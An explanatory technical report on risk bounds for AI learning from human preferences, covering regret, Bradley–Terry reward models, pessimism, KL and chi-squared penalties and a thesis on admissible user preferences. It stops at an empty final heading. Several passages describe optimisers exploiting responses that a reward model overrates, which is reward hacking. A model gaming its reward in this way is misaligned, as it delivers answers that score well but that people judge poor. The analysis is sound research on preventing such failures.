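# Bounded-risk guarantees when AI learns from human preferences

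## How AI learns from human preferences and what a risk bound must state

Many AI systems learn what to do from people's choices instead of from a goal that a programmer specifies. A person may show the system how to do a task or pick the better of two attempts. From these choices the system infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each step or outcome, and then learns behaviour that earns a high total. Engineers use this approach to train robots, and developers of language models use it under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

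People make mistakes, and they can judge only a small part of the situations a system will later face. The learned behaviour may therefore be worse than people wanted, and sometimes harmful. A bounded-risk guarantee is a mathematical limit on how bad the behaviour can be, how often it can be that bad, or both. Two guarantees with the same percentage can mean quite different things.

### A delivery van on a grid

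Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, used a small navigation task that is useful for defining terms. A van moves one cell at a time on a ten-by-ten grid. It loses 1 point for a cell of white road and 2 for a cell of brick. It earns 50 points for reaching the destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the run.

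These points are the reward. A policy is a rule that fixes what the van does in each cell, and the return is the total reward from one run. Suppose the van is three moves from its destination along either of two roads. If it takes the white road, it loses 1 point on each of two cells and then gains 50, so the return is 48. If it takes the brick road, the return is 46. A policy that drives the van over one white cell and into a sheep has a return of −51.

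Regret is how much less a policy earns on average than the best possible policy, under the same reward:

regret = average return of the best policy − average return of this policy

If the best return from this start is 48, the brick road has a regret of 2 and the collision has a regret of 99. The average covers every cell where the van may start and any random events along the way.

A policy with low regret can still have bad runs. Knox and colleagues also describe a choice between a safe action, which always returns 0, and a gamble that is equally likely to win or lose. A loss returns -10. If a win returns 11, the gamble returns 0.5 on average, so it is the best policy and has no regret, yet half of its runs lose 10 points. The safe action has a regret of 0.5 but never loses points.

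The same terms apply to a language model, where the user's prompt is the situation and the answer is the action. A run then usually has a single step, so reward and return are the same number, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*.

### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A driver who always takes the white road may dislike brick slightly or intensely. Doubling every reward would not change the driver's choices, and if every reward were zero, every route would be optimal, including the white road.

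One response is to keep many candidate rewards and give each a probability. Brown and Niekum (2017) do this with a Bayesian method in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the person picks an action with probability proportional to e^(cQ), where Q is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterward, and c measures how reliably the person picks well.

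In a simple example, c = 1 and there are only two candidate rewards, equally likely at the start. Under the first, brick carries twice the penalty of white road, so the white road is worth 2 points more and the driver takes it 88% of the time. Under the second, the two surfaces carry the same penalty and the driver takes the white road half the time. After one demonstration on the white road, the probability that the driver dislikes brick rises from 50% to 64%. After three such demonstrations, it is 85%. The updated probabilities, called the posterior, describe the system's remaining uncertainty about the driver's preferences.

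The reward a system infers depends heavily on the assumed link between what people want and what they do. According to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most algorithms use one of three simple models, all of which assume that the person acts almost optimally, and these models will be wrong in most situations. If a driver takes a road out of habit and the system treats this as a preference, more demonstrations will make the system more confident in the wrong reward.

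### Learning from comparisons

Some tasks are hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of controlling a robot whose body is very unlike a human's. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also mark the clips equal or impossible to compare. An answer took three to five seconds on average, and each experiment needed 30 minutes to five hours of human time.

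To turn such answers into a reward, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the total reward of option A. The white road's total exceeds the brick road's by 48 − 46 = 2, so the formula gives the white road a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 88%. Equal totals give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points is used to estimate each player's chance of winning. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which lowers the 88% to 84% and caps the probability at 95%, however large the difference in reward.

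A reward model is a function that scores behaviour by how much people want it. Training adjusts the model until it gives a high probability to the choices people made. A cost model is trained the same way, but people answer a different question. Chittepu and colleagues use comparisons in which people mark the more harmful of two answers, so a higher score means more harm.

The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the predicted choices between clips of equal length. Knox and colleagues show that adding the constant can still reverse the task. If each step subtracts 1 point until the van arrives, the best policy is to reach the destination quickly. Adding 2 points to each step makes every step worth 1 point, so the best policy is never to arrive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model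 as a proxy, not an absolute measure. A limit of "10 points of harm" means little until someone has fixed the zero point and the scale.

Comparisons can also fail to show how much better one outcome is than another. In the gamble that Knox and colleagues describe, a person who always picked the outcome with the higher reward would rank winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing. The ranking is the same whether winning is worth 9 points or 11, but the gamble is the best action only if winning is worth 11. Under Bradley–Terry, the system learns the size of a difference from how often people disagree or contradict themselves. If the model describes those inconsistencies badly, the learned sizes will be wrong too.

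*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the model:

- preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C;
- a single number captures what people want;
- only the difference between two rewards affects the choice;
- answers are independent across pairs, with no effect from who gives them.

These assumptions often fail in practice. Knox and colleagues tested another, that people judge a clip by the reward inside it. In their example, one car is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it when the clip ends, while another escapes with a scrape. The first car has the higher total reward, although it is about to crash. In 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, the formula predicted the answers better when it used each clip's regret instead of its total reward. The grid task was simple and the researchers had taught people its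 scoring, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. But any cost model that learns from short clips could plausibly miss harm that occurs after a clip ends.

### The parts of a risk bound

Brown and Niekum describe a hypothetical hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using it, the hospital would want a limit on how much worse the robot performs than it should. To be useful, that limit must specify several things.

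A risk bound must state what counts as loss. The loss may be regret, which is an average, or the shortfall in a single run. It may also be a harm score from a cost model, or whether the system made an error.

Loss also needs a baseline. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) compare a robot's policy either with the best policy under the person's reward or with one that people already know to be safe but not the best. For comparisons with the best policy, they divide regret by the gap in average return between the best policy and one that acts at random. If a van moving at random had an average return of −2, the gap would be 50 points and the brick road's regret of 2 would be 4%. A person can set a limit on that scale without knowing what a point is worth. Chittepu and colleagues require only that average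 harm stay below a fixed level, with no comparison policy.

The risk limit, τ, is the largest acceptable loss or harm. The quantile level, q, is the share of cases that the bound must cover, such as 95%. The error allowance, δ, is the largest acceptable probability that the procedure approves something over the limit. Papers use these letters differently. Brown and Niekum use α for the share that a bound must cover, while much of statistics uses it for the share that may fail. δ can refer to either a share of cases or the probability of a faulty approval. This text uses τ, q and δ as defined here.

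Finally, a bound must state what happens after a failure. Brown and Niekum's robot would ask for more demonstrations. The algorithm that Chittepu and colleagues propose returns "No Solution Found" if a policy fails its safety test, and the operator may go back to an earlier model. They assume this outcome is safe, so an algorithm that rejected every policy would always satisfy the guarantee. The rate of approval therefore matters too. The guarantee also doesn't cover the earlier model unless someone has tested it separately.

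A guarantee for a single test also does not cover a search that continues until a policy passes, because each additional test is another chance to approve an unacceptable policy. If developers test ten unacceptable policies independently, each with δ = 5%, the chance of approving at least one may be as high as 40%.

### Four meanings of "at most 5% risk"

A percentage describes something that varies. This field has four main candidates for what varies, and each gives "at most 5% risk" a different meaning for the van.

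| Source of chance | What varies | What "at most 5% risk" promises |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the environment | Events during a run | At most 5% of runs lose more than τ |
| Uncertainty about the person's reward | The rewards that fit the human data | The probability that the policy's regret exceeds τ under the person's reward is at most 5% |
| The draw of the data | The sample used for training or testing | If developers repeated the whole procedure with new data, at most 5% of attempts would approve a policy over τ |
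| The next case | The situation that the system meets in use | The chance of an error on the next delivery is at most 5% |

Protection against bad luck and protection against a mistaken reward are different, though easy to confuse. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that earlier work on uncertainty about the task averages out the luck within each possible version of the task. This can hide losses. In the gamble, if the system is certain that winning earns 11 points, a bound on regret shows no risk even though half of the runs lose 10. Conversely, a van may finish every run without incident while following a reward that doesn't match what its owner wants.

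A guarantee over the random draw of the data applies to the procedure, not to the particular policy it produces. That policy is either over the risk limit or under it, and δ doesn't measure how far over it might be. A Bayesian bound on the person's reward does give a probability that this particular policy is within the limit, but that probability depends on the candidate rewards, their prior probabilities and the assumed model of human choice.

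The guarantee about the next case often averages over the draw of the data as well. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, explains that when methods use labelled examples to decide how cautious a prediction must be, their usual guarantee averages over those examples, the next input and its correct answer. But an operator has only one set of examples, and the error rate it produces may be above or below the average. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) describes a stronger, two-part guarantee, in which the error rate stays below a limit with a stated probability over the draw of the examples.

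The error rate an operator can be confident of staying below can be much higher than the average rate. Under a standard inequality that Colombo uses, if a method has an average error rate of 5% and uses n examples, its true error rate exceeds 5% + γ with a probability of at most e^(−2nγ²). With 1,000 examples and γ = 4%, that probability is about 4%, so the operator can be 96% confident that the error rate is below 9%. The inequality is conservative, and the true rate will often be closer to 5%.

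Even a correct average can hide errors that are concentrated in one place. A van that fails on half of its deliveries from one tenth of the grid, and never fails elsewhere, has an average error rate of 5%, but the people who live in that tenth face an error rate of 50%.

### From tolerance to cutoff

The values of τ, δ and q make up the risk tolerance. Someone has to choose them, because data cannot determine them. The cutoff is the observed value at which the procedure switches from accepting to rejecting, and it is calculated from the tolerance and the data.

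Suppose the van's owner calls a run bad if it falls more than τ = 10 points short of the best policy's average. The owner wants at least q = 95% of runs to avoid this, and accepts at most a δ = 5% chance of approving a policy that doesn't meet that standard. Developers fix the policy, then make 100 independent test runs under the conditions of real use. The owner can approve the policy only if at most 1 of those runs is bad. A policy with a true bad-run rate of 5% would produce 1 or no bad runs about 4% of the time, which is within δ, but it would produce 2 or fewer about 12% of the time, which is above δ.

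With 1,000 test runs and the same tolerance, the cutoff rises to 38 bad runs, or 3.8%. With fewer than 59 runs, the van cannot be approved even if none of them is bad.

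## Standard guarantees: an accurate reward model and low regret

Most theory on learning from human preferences aims to prove low regret. A typical proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's regret is at most some number ε, and that ε shrinks as the data grow.

There are good reasons to treat such a proof as a safety guarantee. If people strongly dislike a harmful answer, its reward is low, and a system that gave it often would have high regret. Suppose a harmful answer is always worth at least 10 points less than the best answer to the same prompt. A language model with a regret of 0.1 can give harmful answers at most 0.1 / 10 = 1% of the time. The developers need no separate definition of harm, and the same proof also shows that the model is useful.

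### Matching an expert's behaviour

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a system can perform about as well as an expert without ever finding out what the expert's reward is. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just collided or is in the middle lane. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. A policy's feature counts, μ, are the average totals of each feature over a run, with later steps counting slightly less. The average return is then the weights multiplied by the feature counts, which gives a short proof:

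|w·μ(policy) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(policy) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

The bars ‖ ‖ denote straight-line length. Because the length of w is at most 1, if the two sets of feature counts are within distance ε of each other, the two average returns differ by at most ε, whatever the weights are.

Suppose the van's owner drives over 5.0 cells of white road and 2.0 of brick on an average delivery, while the van drives over 4.6 and 2.3. Both always arrive and never hit a sheep. If all steps count equally, the distance between these averages is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. Brown and Niekum tighten this to the largest single difference, 0.4, because the worst possible weights put all the weight on one feature. The sizes of the van's weights add up to 1 + 2 + 50 + 50 = 103, so the limit in points is 0.4 × 103, or about 41. The van actually loses 0.2 points, because its average return is 40.8 and the owner's is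 41. The limit is loose because it also covers an owner who cares only about white road.

The algorithm finds a matching policy in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the set and return to step 2.

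Abbeel and Ng prove that the rounds end, and they show how many demonstrations are enough for any chosen ε and δ. When the algorithm stops, at least one policy in the set is within ε of the expert under the true reward. A designer can test the policies by hand and pick one that performs acceptably, or the system can pick one at random before each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature counts close to the expert's. However, a van could match its owner's average distance from sheep by passing much too close on half of its runs and much too far away on the others.

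The proof compares the system with the expert, so, as Brown and Niekum point out, it limits regret only if the expert's policy is optimal. If the expert falls 5 points short of the best policy, the system may fall up to 5 + ε points short. The features must also capture what the expert cares about. If they leave out part of the reward, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest amount they miss in any situation.

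### Estimating a reward from comparisons

The usual way to train a reward model, by making people's recorded choices as probable as possible, is called maximum likelihood. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this method under the Bradley–Terry formula. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a prompt and response. For a language model, developers could take these features from the network with its last layer removed. If the comparisons are varied enough to determine all the weights, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

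error on the compared pairs ≤ C × K × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

The left side is the root mean square error in the estimated reward difference between the two responses in each pair. On the right, n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. K equals 2 + e^(M) + e^(−M), where M is the largest reward that the assumptions allow.

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this limit. Requiring more confidence raises it only slightly. With 100 features, cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the limit by only 2%. The range of rewards matters much more, since K is about 5 when M is 1 and about 150 when M is 5. People almost always choose the better of two very unequal responses, so their choices give little information about the size of the difference.

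The limit applies to the pairs that people compared, but a policy may choose responses that rarely appeared in those pairs. Suppose a response is worth 2 points less than the best one and appears in a single comparison, against the best. If it wins, which happens 12% of the time, maximum likelihood gives it the highest reward allowed, because a higher reward always makes that win more probable. A policy that takes the response with the highest estimated reward will then choose it every time. The average regret is 0.12 × 2 = 0.24, and more comparisons of other responses don't reduce it.

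Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen even with only four possible actions. In their example, the greedy policy has an average regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one.

### Pessimism

Their remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each policy by the lowest average reward that any reward function within the error bound gives it. This score is the policy's estimated average reward minus a penalty, which is larger for policies whose responses differ from the ones people compared. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest score. In the example, a response with one lucky win has a high estimate but a large penalty, so a well-tested response beats it.

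An example shows why regret is low. Suppose the error bound holds and the best policy has a true average of 1 and a penalty of 0.2. Its estimated average is then at least 0.8, so its pessimistic score is at least 0.6. The algorithm must return a policy with a pessimistic score at least as high. A policy's true average is never below its pessimistic score, so the returned policy's true average is at least 0.6 and regret is at most 0.4.

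The comparisons need to cover the best policy but not every bad one, a condition theorists call single-policy coverage. Regret then falls in proportion to 1/√n, and Zhu and colleagues show that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage. If people have never compared anything like the best responses, regret against the best policy may stay high, but the proof still limits regret against any other policy that the comparisons cover.

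Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, address the same weakness with a prior, a starting belief that they update with data. They treat each comparison as a vote on whether a run beats the average run. If every winning probability is equally likely at the start, one win out of one gives an estimate of 67%, while 80 wins out of 100 give 79%, so the run with more evidence now ranks higher. They then train the policy to do well in its worst cases instead of on average. In maze and robot tasks, their method outperformed others, especially in the worst cases.

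Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. Developers of language models usually penalize the trained model for moving away from the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their response probabilities. Zhu and colleagues think their analysis justifies this practice, but later work found that the KL penalty can be too weak.

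### Low average error with high regret

Suppose a model can give 1,000 responses to a prompt and originally gives each equally often. One response is worth −10, but the reward model scores it +2. The reward model scores the others correctly, and the best of them is worth 1. The mean squared error is only 12² / 1,000 = 0.144. But an optimiser picks the response with the highest score, so it always picks the bad one, and the regret is 1 − (−10) = 11.

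With 10,000 responses, the mean squared error would be 0.0144 and the regret would still be 11. However low the average error is, it doesn't guarantee low regret. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, describes this mechanism, in which optimisation can concentrate on the responses that the reward model overrates most. In practice, these may be repetitive or overly long answers that score well but that people consider poor.

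Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a formula for how much damage a given average error can do. They define coverage, C, as the average of this ratio over the responses that a policy gives:

chance that the policy gives the response / chance that the original model gives it

For any policy, a standard inequality then gives:

average error on the policy's responses ≤ √(C × mean squared error)

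A policy that always gives the same one of 1,000 equally frequent responses has C = 1,000. The limit is √(1,000 × 0.144) = 12, which is exactly the error on the bad response. Huang and colleagues prove that the dependence on coverage is unavoidable. For any method, regret is in some cases at least a quarter of √(C × mean squared error), where C is the coverage of the best policy. For these numbers, that is 3 points.

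The formula also shows that low error ensures low regret under either of two conditions. The first is that the error is much lower. If the mean squared error over the 1,000 responses is at most 0.00025 (576 times smaller than 0.144), no single score can be wrong by more than 0.5, so the greedy choice has a regret of at most 1. The second is a limit on how far the policy moves from the original model. If no response may become more than ten times as frequent as before, the bad one appears at most 1% of the time and adds at most 0.11 to regret. However, one answer in a hundred may still be worth −10, and the same limit prevents the best response from appearing more than 1% of the time.

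Best-of-N, a common way to use a reward model, draws N answers from the original model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. N limits the amount of optimisation. In the example, the bad response appears among 10 answers about 1% of the time, but among 1,000 answers about 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high.

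Huang and colleagues propose a different penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than the KL penalty when a policy makes a rare response common. Suppose all 999 other responses are worth 1 and the penalty has strength 0.1. The policy that maximizes the learned score minus the penalty gives the bad response 96% of the time with the KL penalty and 1.1% of the time with the chi-squared penalty. The two strengths aren't strictly comparable, and a KL penalty of strength 1 would reduce the share to 0.3%. But Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that in some cases no strength of KL penalty achieves the best possible guarantee. Their method achieves it up to a constant factor, and in their experiments accuracy hardly fell as N grew.

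### Work that narrows the gap

Much of the theory from 2025 and 2026 tries to find when a small error in the reward model is enough. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a bound for policies trained with a KL penalty. If b is 1 divided by the strength of the penalty, then:

regret ≤ (b / 2) × coverage × variance of the reward model's error

Regret here includes the penalty for moving away from the original model. Coverage is the largest ratio between how often a policy gives a response and how often people are asked about that response. The bound uses the highest coverage among all the policies that arise as the learned reward changes gradually into the true one.

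In the example with 999 good responses, suppose developers are equally likely to ask people about each response. With a penalty of strength 1, coverage is 2.7 and the bound is about 0.2 points. With a strength of 0.1, coverage is 957 and the bound is nearly 700 points, which is useless because the scores span only 12 points. Developers can also improve the bound by asking people about the responses that an optimised policy is likely to give.

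Including the penalty in the goal can also make learning faster. Regret may then fall in proportion to 1/n, so four times the data cuts it to a quarter instead of a half. According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), the first proof of this rate for a fixed dataset required the data to cover all policies. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) uses pessimism to reach the same rate for another form of the penalty when the data cover only the best policy.

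For tasks with several steps, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) gives 1/n guarantees both with and without pessimism. Without pessimism, the proof's data requirement includes a factor that grows exponentially with the square of the number of steps. Pessimism removes this factor, which is e^12, or about 160,000, for three steps and a penalty parameter of 1. Both data requirements are upper limits, so the real difference may be smaller. Even with these faster rates, the best penalised policy may be harmful if the original model is harmful and the penalty is strong.

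A high average error can also be harmless. If a reward model scores every response to a prompt 5 points too high, its mean squared error is 25, but its top-scored response is still the best one, so there is no regret. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases its regret bounds on the error that remains after subtracting each prompt's average error. The paper compares fitting numerical ratings directly with fitting the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. Fitting differences removes any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, and in one of the paper's constructed cases it succeeds where fitting the ratings fails. For linear reward models, neither method is always better, because taking differences can make the estimates noisier.

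*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) extends regret guarantees to deep-network reward models. Its proof uses the gap between the best response and the second best. When that gap is wide, only a large error can make the reward model score the wrong response highest. This helps when errors are small everywhere, but in the example an error of 12 would reverse the ranking despite an 11-point gap.

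As training changes the policy, old comparisons may become less relevant. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes giving each one a weight that reflects how likely the current policy is to produce its responses, and gives an error bound for the corrected reward model. Reweighting can't help with a response that appears in no comparison, but new comparisons can. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses new comparisons to correct a reward function that developers have already written. Under the Bradley–Terry model and some further assumptions, its method matches earlier regret bounds up to a constant factor.

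Coverage can also get worse during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a case in which the original model gives a second response twice as often as the best one. Training by gradient steps moves probability away from worthless responses, so the average reward keeps rising. But the best response becomes exponentially rare before training eventually recovers it, even when the gradients are exact. Developers who collected new comparisons in the middle of such training would almost never see the best response, and they could not detect the problem from the rising reward.

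### When a regret bound serves as a risk bound

A guarantee that regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ is a risk bound. It specifies the loss, the baseline and the chance of failure over the draw of the data. If ε is no larger than the risk limit τ, the policy is acceptable by that measure.

Usually, though, the data determine ε and the user has to accept the result. In Abbeel and Ng's method, by contrast, the user chooses ε and δ first, then collects enough demonstrations to meet them. In principle, users could also solve the other formulas for n. But Zhu and colleagues' bound contains an unspecified constant and the coverage of the best policy, which depends on the unknown reward. Huang and colleagues likewise note that the best strength for their penalty depends on quantities that developers may not know. So an owner who would accept a regret of 2 points often can't tell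 whether ε is below 2.

These proofs also don't measure harm separately from reward. Each collision with a sheep loses 99 points, so an average regret of 2 points could mean that the van takes the brick road on every delivery, or that it hits a sheep on one delivery in 50. To guarantee the owner at most one collision in 10,000 deliveries, a regret bound would have to be below 0.01 points. The van would then also have to avoid almost every unnecessary cell of brick, because a regret bound puts collisions and slow roads in the same total. A separate limit on collisions could keep them that rare while still allowing the van some unnecessary brick.

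The algorithms also usually return a policy no matter how weak the evidence is. With very few comparisons, ε may exceed the whole range of possible rewards. The guarantee is then true but rules nothing out, and the pessimistic algorithm still returns whichever policy scores highest.

The pessimistic score that Zhu and colleagues define can measure a policy against a fixed reference. If that reference is a policy people already trust, the score is a lower limit on the improvement over it. Developers could add a rule to reject any policy that scores below −τ and keep the trusted one. The limit holds for all policies at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so searching through many policies for one that passes would not weaken it. Developers would first need a numerical value for the constant C.

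## Acceptable as no worse than the best policy's own bad runs

A regret bound limits how far a policy's average return may fall below the best policy's, but someone still has to decide how large a shortfall is acceptable. One proposal bases that limit on the best policy's own bad runs. Anyone willing to use the best policy already accepts that bad luck will sometimes give it low returns, so a policy learned from a user's preferences could count as acceptable if its returns are no lower than those.

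Tripathi's master's thesis at the University of Colorado Boulder, *Breaking the Tie* (2023), turned this idea into a test of which human preferences a robot can safely learn. The test relies on an unusual definition of preference, which also appears in a poster by Tripathi, Cao and Hayes, *Preference is a Tie-Breaker, A New Definition for Reinforcement Learning*.

### Preference as a tie-breaker

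On this definition, a preference can exist only where several options have the same average return. If one option is better for the task, the task reward already determines what to do, and choosing another is a mistake. Tripathi and colleagues extend the definition to options close enough that a person treats them as equal, such as receiving $1,000,000 or $1,000,001.

In the thesis, Tripathi gives the example of someone who wants coffee on the way to work. Two shops have the same products and prices and are equally far away, but shop A plays loud music in the morning. A person who wants a calm morning goes to shop B, so the preference for quiet breaks the tie. If shop B is slightly farther away, the person may still treat the two as equal. If shop B requires a very long detour, choosing it may no longer be reasonable. Tripathi wants to find how much farther away shop B can be before that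 happens.

The poster divides users into three classes by comparing their reward with the true reward for the task:

- **Identical:** the person's reward agrees with the task reward.
- **Admissible:** the rewards differ, but the person's policy still meets a baseline for success.
- **Inadmissible:** the person's policy falls below the baseline, so the system should not adapt to it.

For the delivery van, the white road returns 48 points and the brick road 46. If the baseline is 40, an owner's preference for the brick road is admissible, but the preference of an owner whose usual route runs into a sheep is not. If the baseline were 47, neither preference would be admissible.

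One way to set the baseline would be to measure how large a difference people ignore. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, do this with several rewards in order of priority. A lower-priority reward affects a choice only if the options do not differ significantly on the higher-priority ones. Suppose travel time has priority over quiet, and shop A is d minutes closer. In a simple version of their model:

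P(A is significantly better on time) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − ε))

Here ε is the difference at which this probability reaches 50%. If ε is 5 minutes and the person always picks the quieter shop when the times seem equal, they go to shop B 95% of the time when it is 2 minutes farther away, 50% at 5 minutes, and less than 1% at 10 minutes. Hüyük and colleagues learn both ε and the rewards from people's choices.

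But ε only describes what a person does. Someone who regularly drove 40 extra minutes for a quiet shop would have a very large ε, and the model would treat the detour as a tie. To call that preference unreasonable, a designer needs a standard that doesn't come from the same person's choices, and Tripathi takes that standard from the task.

### How the test works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the true task reward as given, and use reinforcement learning to find the best policy.
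2. Run that policy many times in an environment with random events, and record the return of each run.
3. Set the cutoff at the value above which 95% of these returns lie.
4. Infer the user's reward from demonstrations, and compute a policy from it.
5. Run the user's policy many times, and compare its returns with the cutoff.

Tripathi describes the threshold as "the worst case performance of the best policy", although one in 20 of the best policy's runs falls below it. She calls it δ, which in this report means the error allowance, but the procedure has no error allowance. In this report's terms, the designer chooses only the quantile level, q = 95%. The risk limit τ is then the distance from the best policy's average return down to the threshold, so it depends on how much luck affects the task.

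For step 4, Tripathi uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Like Brown and Niekum's method, it assumes that a person picks better options exponentially more often, but the options it compares are whole routes. Tripathi's method starts with a guess at the reward, predicts how often the person would visit each state, and adjusts the reward until the predictions match the demonstrations.

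The inferred reward can have the right pattern but the wrong scale. In a class project, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Entropy Formulation*, Tripathi, Reed and Chakraborty (2022) tried the method on a three-by-three grid with a single rewarding cell. The highest inferred reward averaged about 2 when that cell was worth 1 point, and about 4.8 when it was worth 10. Step 5 therefore makes sense only if both policies are scored with the task reward. The inferred reward is useful for finding the user's policy, but its values can't be compared with the cutoff.

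The test also applies to the computed policy, which may be better than the person's own behaviour. If an owner carelessly takes the brick road on 12% of trips, the method infers that the white road is better, and the policy that maximizes the inferred reward takes the white road every time.

### The grid game and the highway simulation

Tripathi tried the test in two simulations. The first is a game on a five-by-five grid. Reaching the goal earns 20 points and hitting a bomb subtracts 3, and either one ends the game. Another cell earns 1 point without ending the game, each cell in a row of lava subtracts 1, and every step has a small penalty.

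The second is a three-lane highway, where a car must drive for 30 time steps without a collision. It earns 10 points for finishing, and the reward also favours a suitable speed, a safe distance from other cars and few lane changes. Tripathi controlled the car with a keyboard to produce demonstrations of different driving styles.

| Simulated user | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, first user | Reaches the goal but misses the extra point | Acceptable |
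| Grid, second user | Hits the bomb | Unacceptable |
| Grid, third user | Takes a longer route and sometimes gets both rewards | Partly acceptable |
| Highway, first driver | Speeds, drives too close, overtakes often and crashes | Unacceptable |
| Highway, second driver | Sometimes speeds or drives too close but doesn't crash | Partly acceptable |

For the partly acceptable users, Tripathi discarded the runs below the cutoff and trained a new policy on the rest. In the grid game, a map of the cells the new policy visited shows that it avoided a risky path around the bomb. She reports that the new highway policy did not drive dangerously either.

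These results are plots and descriptions of individual cases. Tripathi gives no failure rates from before or after the filtering and proves no theorem about the policies that pass. The clearest cases are also easy, since the first two grid users differ by more than 20 points and almost any cutoff between success and failure would separate them. The users in the middle would test the 95% rule better, but she reports no numerical results for them.

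The work also appears not to have led to a journal or conference paper. Tripathi's list of her research includes it only as a 2023 thesis. Her later work with other colleagues is on a different subject. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) study bias when language models judge answers in place of people.

### A worked example

Suppose the best policy's returns are normally distributed with an average of 16 and a standard deviation of 2. The user's policy has an average of 14 and the same standard deviation. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the cutoff for the best policy's worst 5% of runs is 16 − 1.645 × 2 ≈ 12.7.

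| Share of the best policy's runs below the cutoff | Cutoff | Share of the user's runs below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.4 | 39% |
| 5% | 12.7 | 26% |
| 1% | 11.3 | 9% |

A higher percentage q makes this test more lenient. A cutoff that 99% of the best policy's runs exceed is lower than one that 90% exceed, so more of the user's runs pass. In most guarantees, covering 99% of cases is more demanding than covering 90%, but here an operator who raised q to be more careful would weaken the test.

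The table also doesn't determine whether the user's policy is acceptable, because Tripathi doesn't say how many of its runs are allowed to fall below the cutoff. At one point she defines the threshold as a distance from the best policy's expected reward, which suggests comparing averages. The user's policy would then pass, because its average of 14 is above the cutoff of 12.7. But a policy with an average of 12.8 would also pass, even though 48% of its runs would be below the cutoff.

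The rule could also allow the user low runs only as often as the best policy has them, 5% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, the user would then need an average of 16, which rules out any preference that lowers the average. A user with an average of 14 would pass only with a standard deviation below about 0.78. A workable rule probably needs a second, larger share for the user, such as 30%, and whether the user passes would depend on that share.

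Even the first share is slightly ambiguous, because Tripathi sets the lower limit at the value "within which 95% of the samples from the optimal policy lie". If this means that 5% of runs may fall below the limit, the cutoff is 12.7. If it means the middle 95%, with 2.5% on each side, the cutoff is 12.1 and only 17% of the user's runs fail. The first reading fits better because her upper limit is the best policy's highest return.

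The cutoff is also an estimate from a limited number of runs. With 100 runs of the best policy, the typical error would be about 0.4 points, and with 10,000 runs it would be about 0.04. Tripathi uses a large number of runs but gives no confidence bound for the cutoff.

### How luck changes the cutoff

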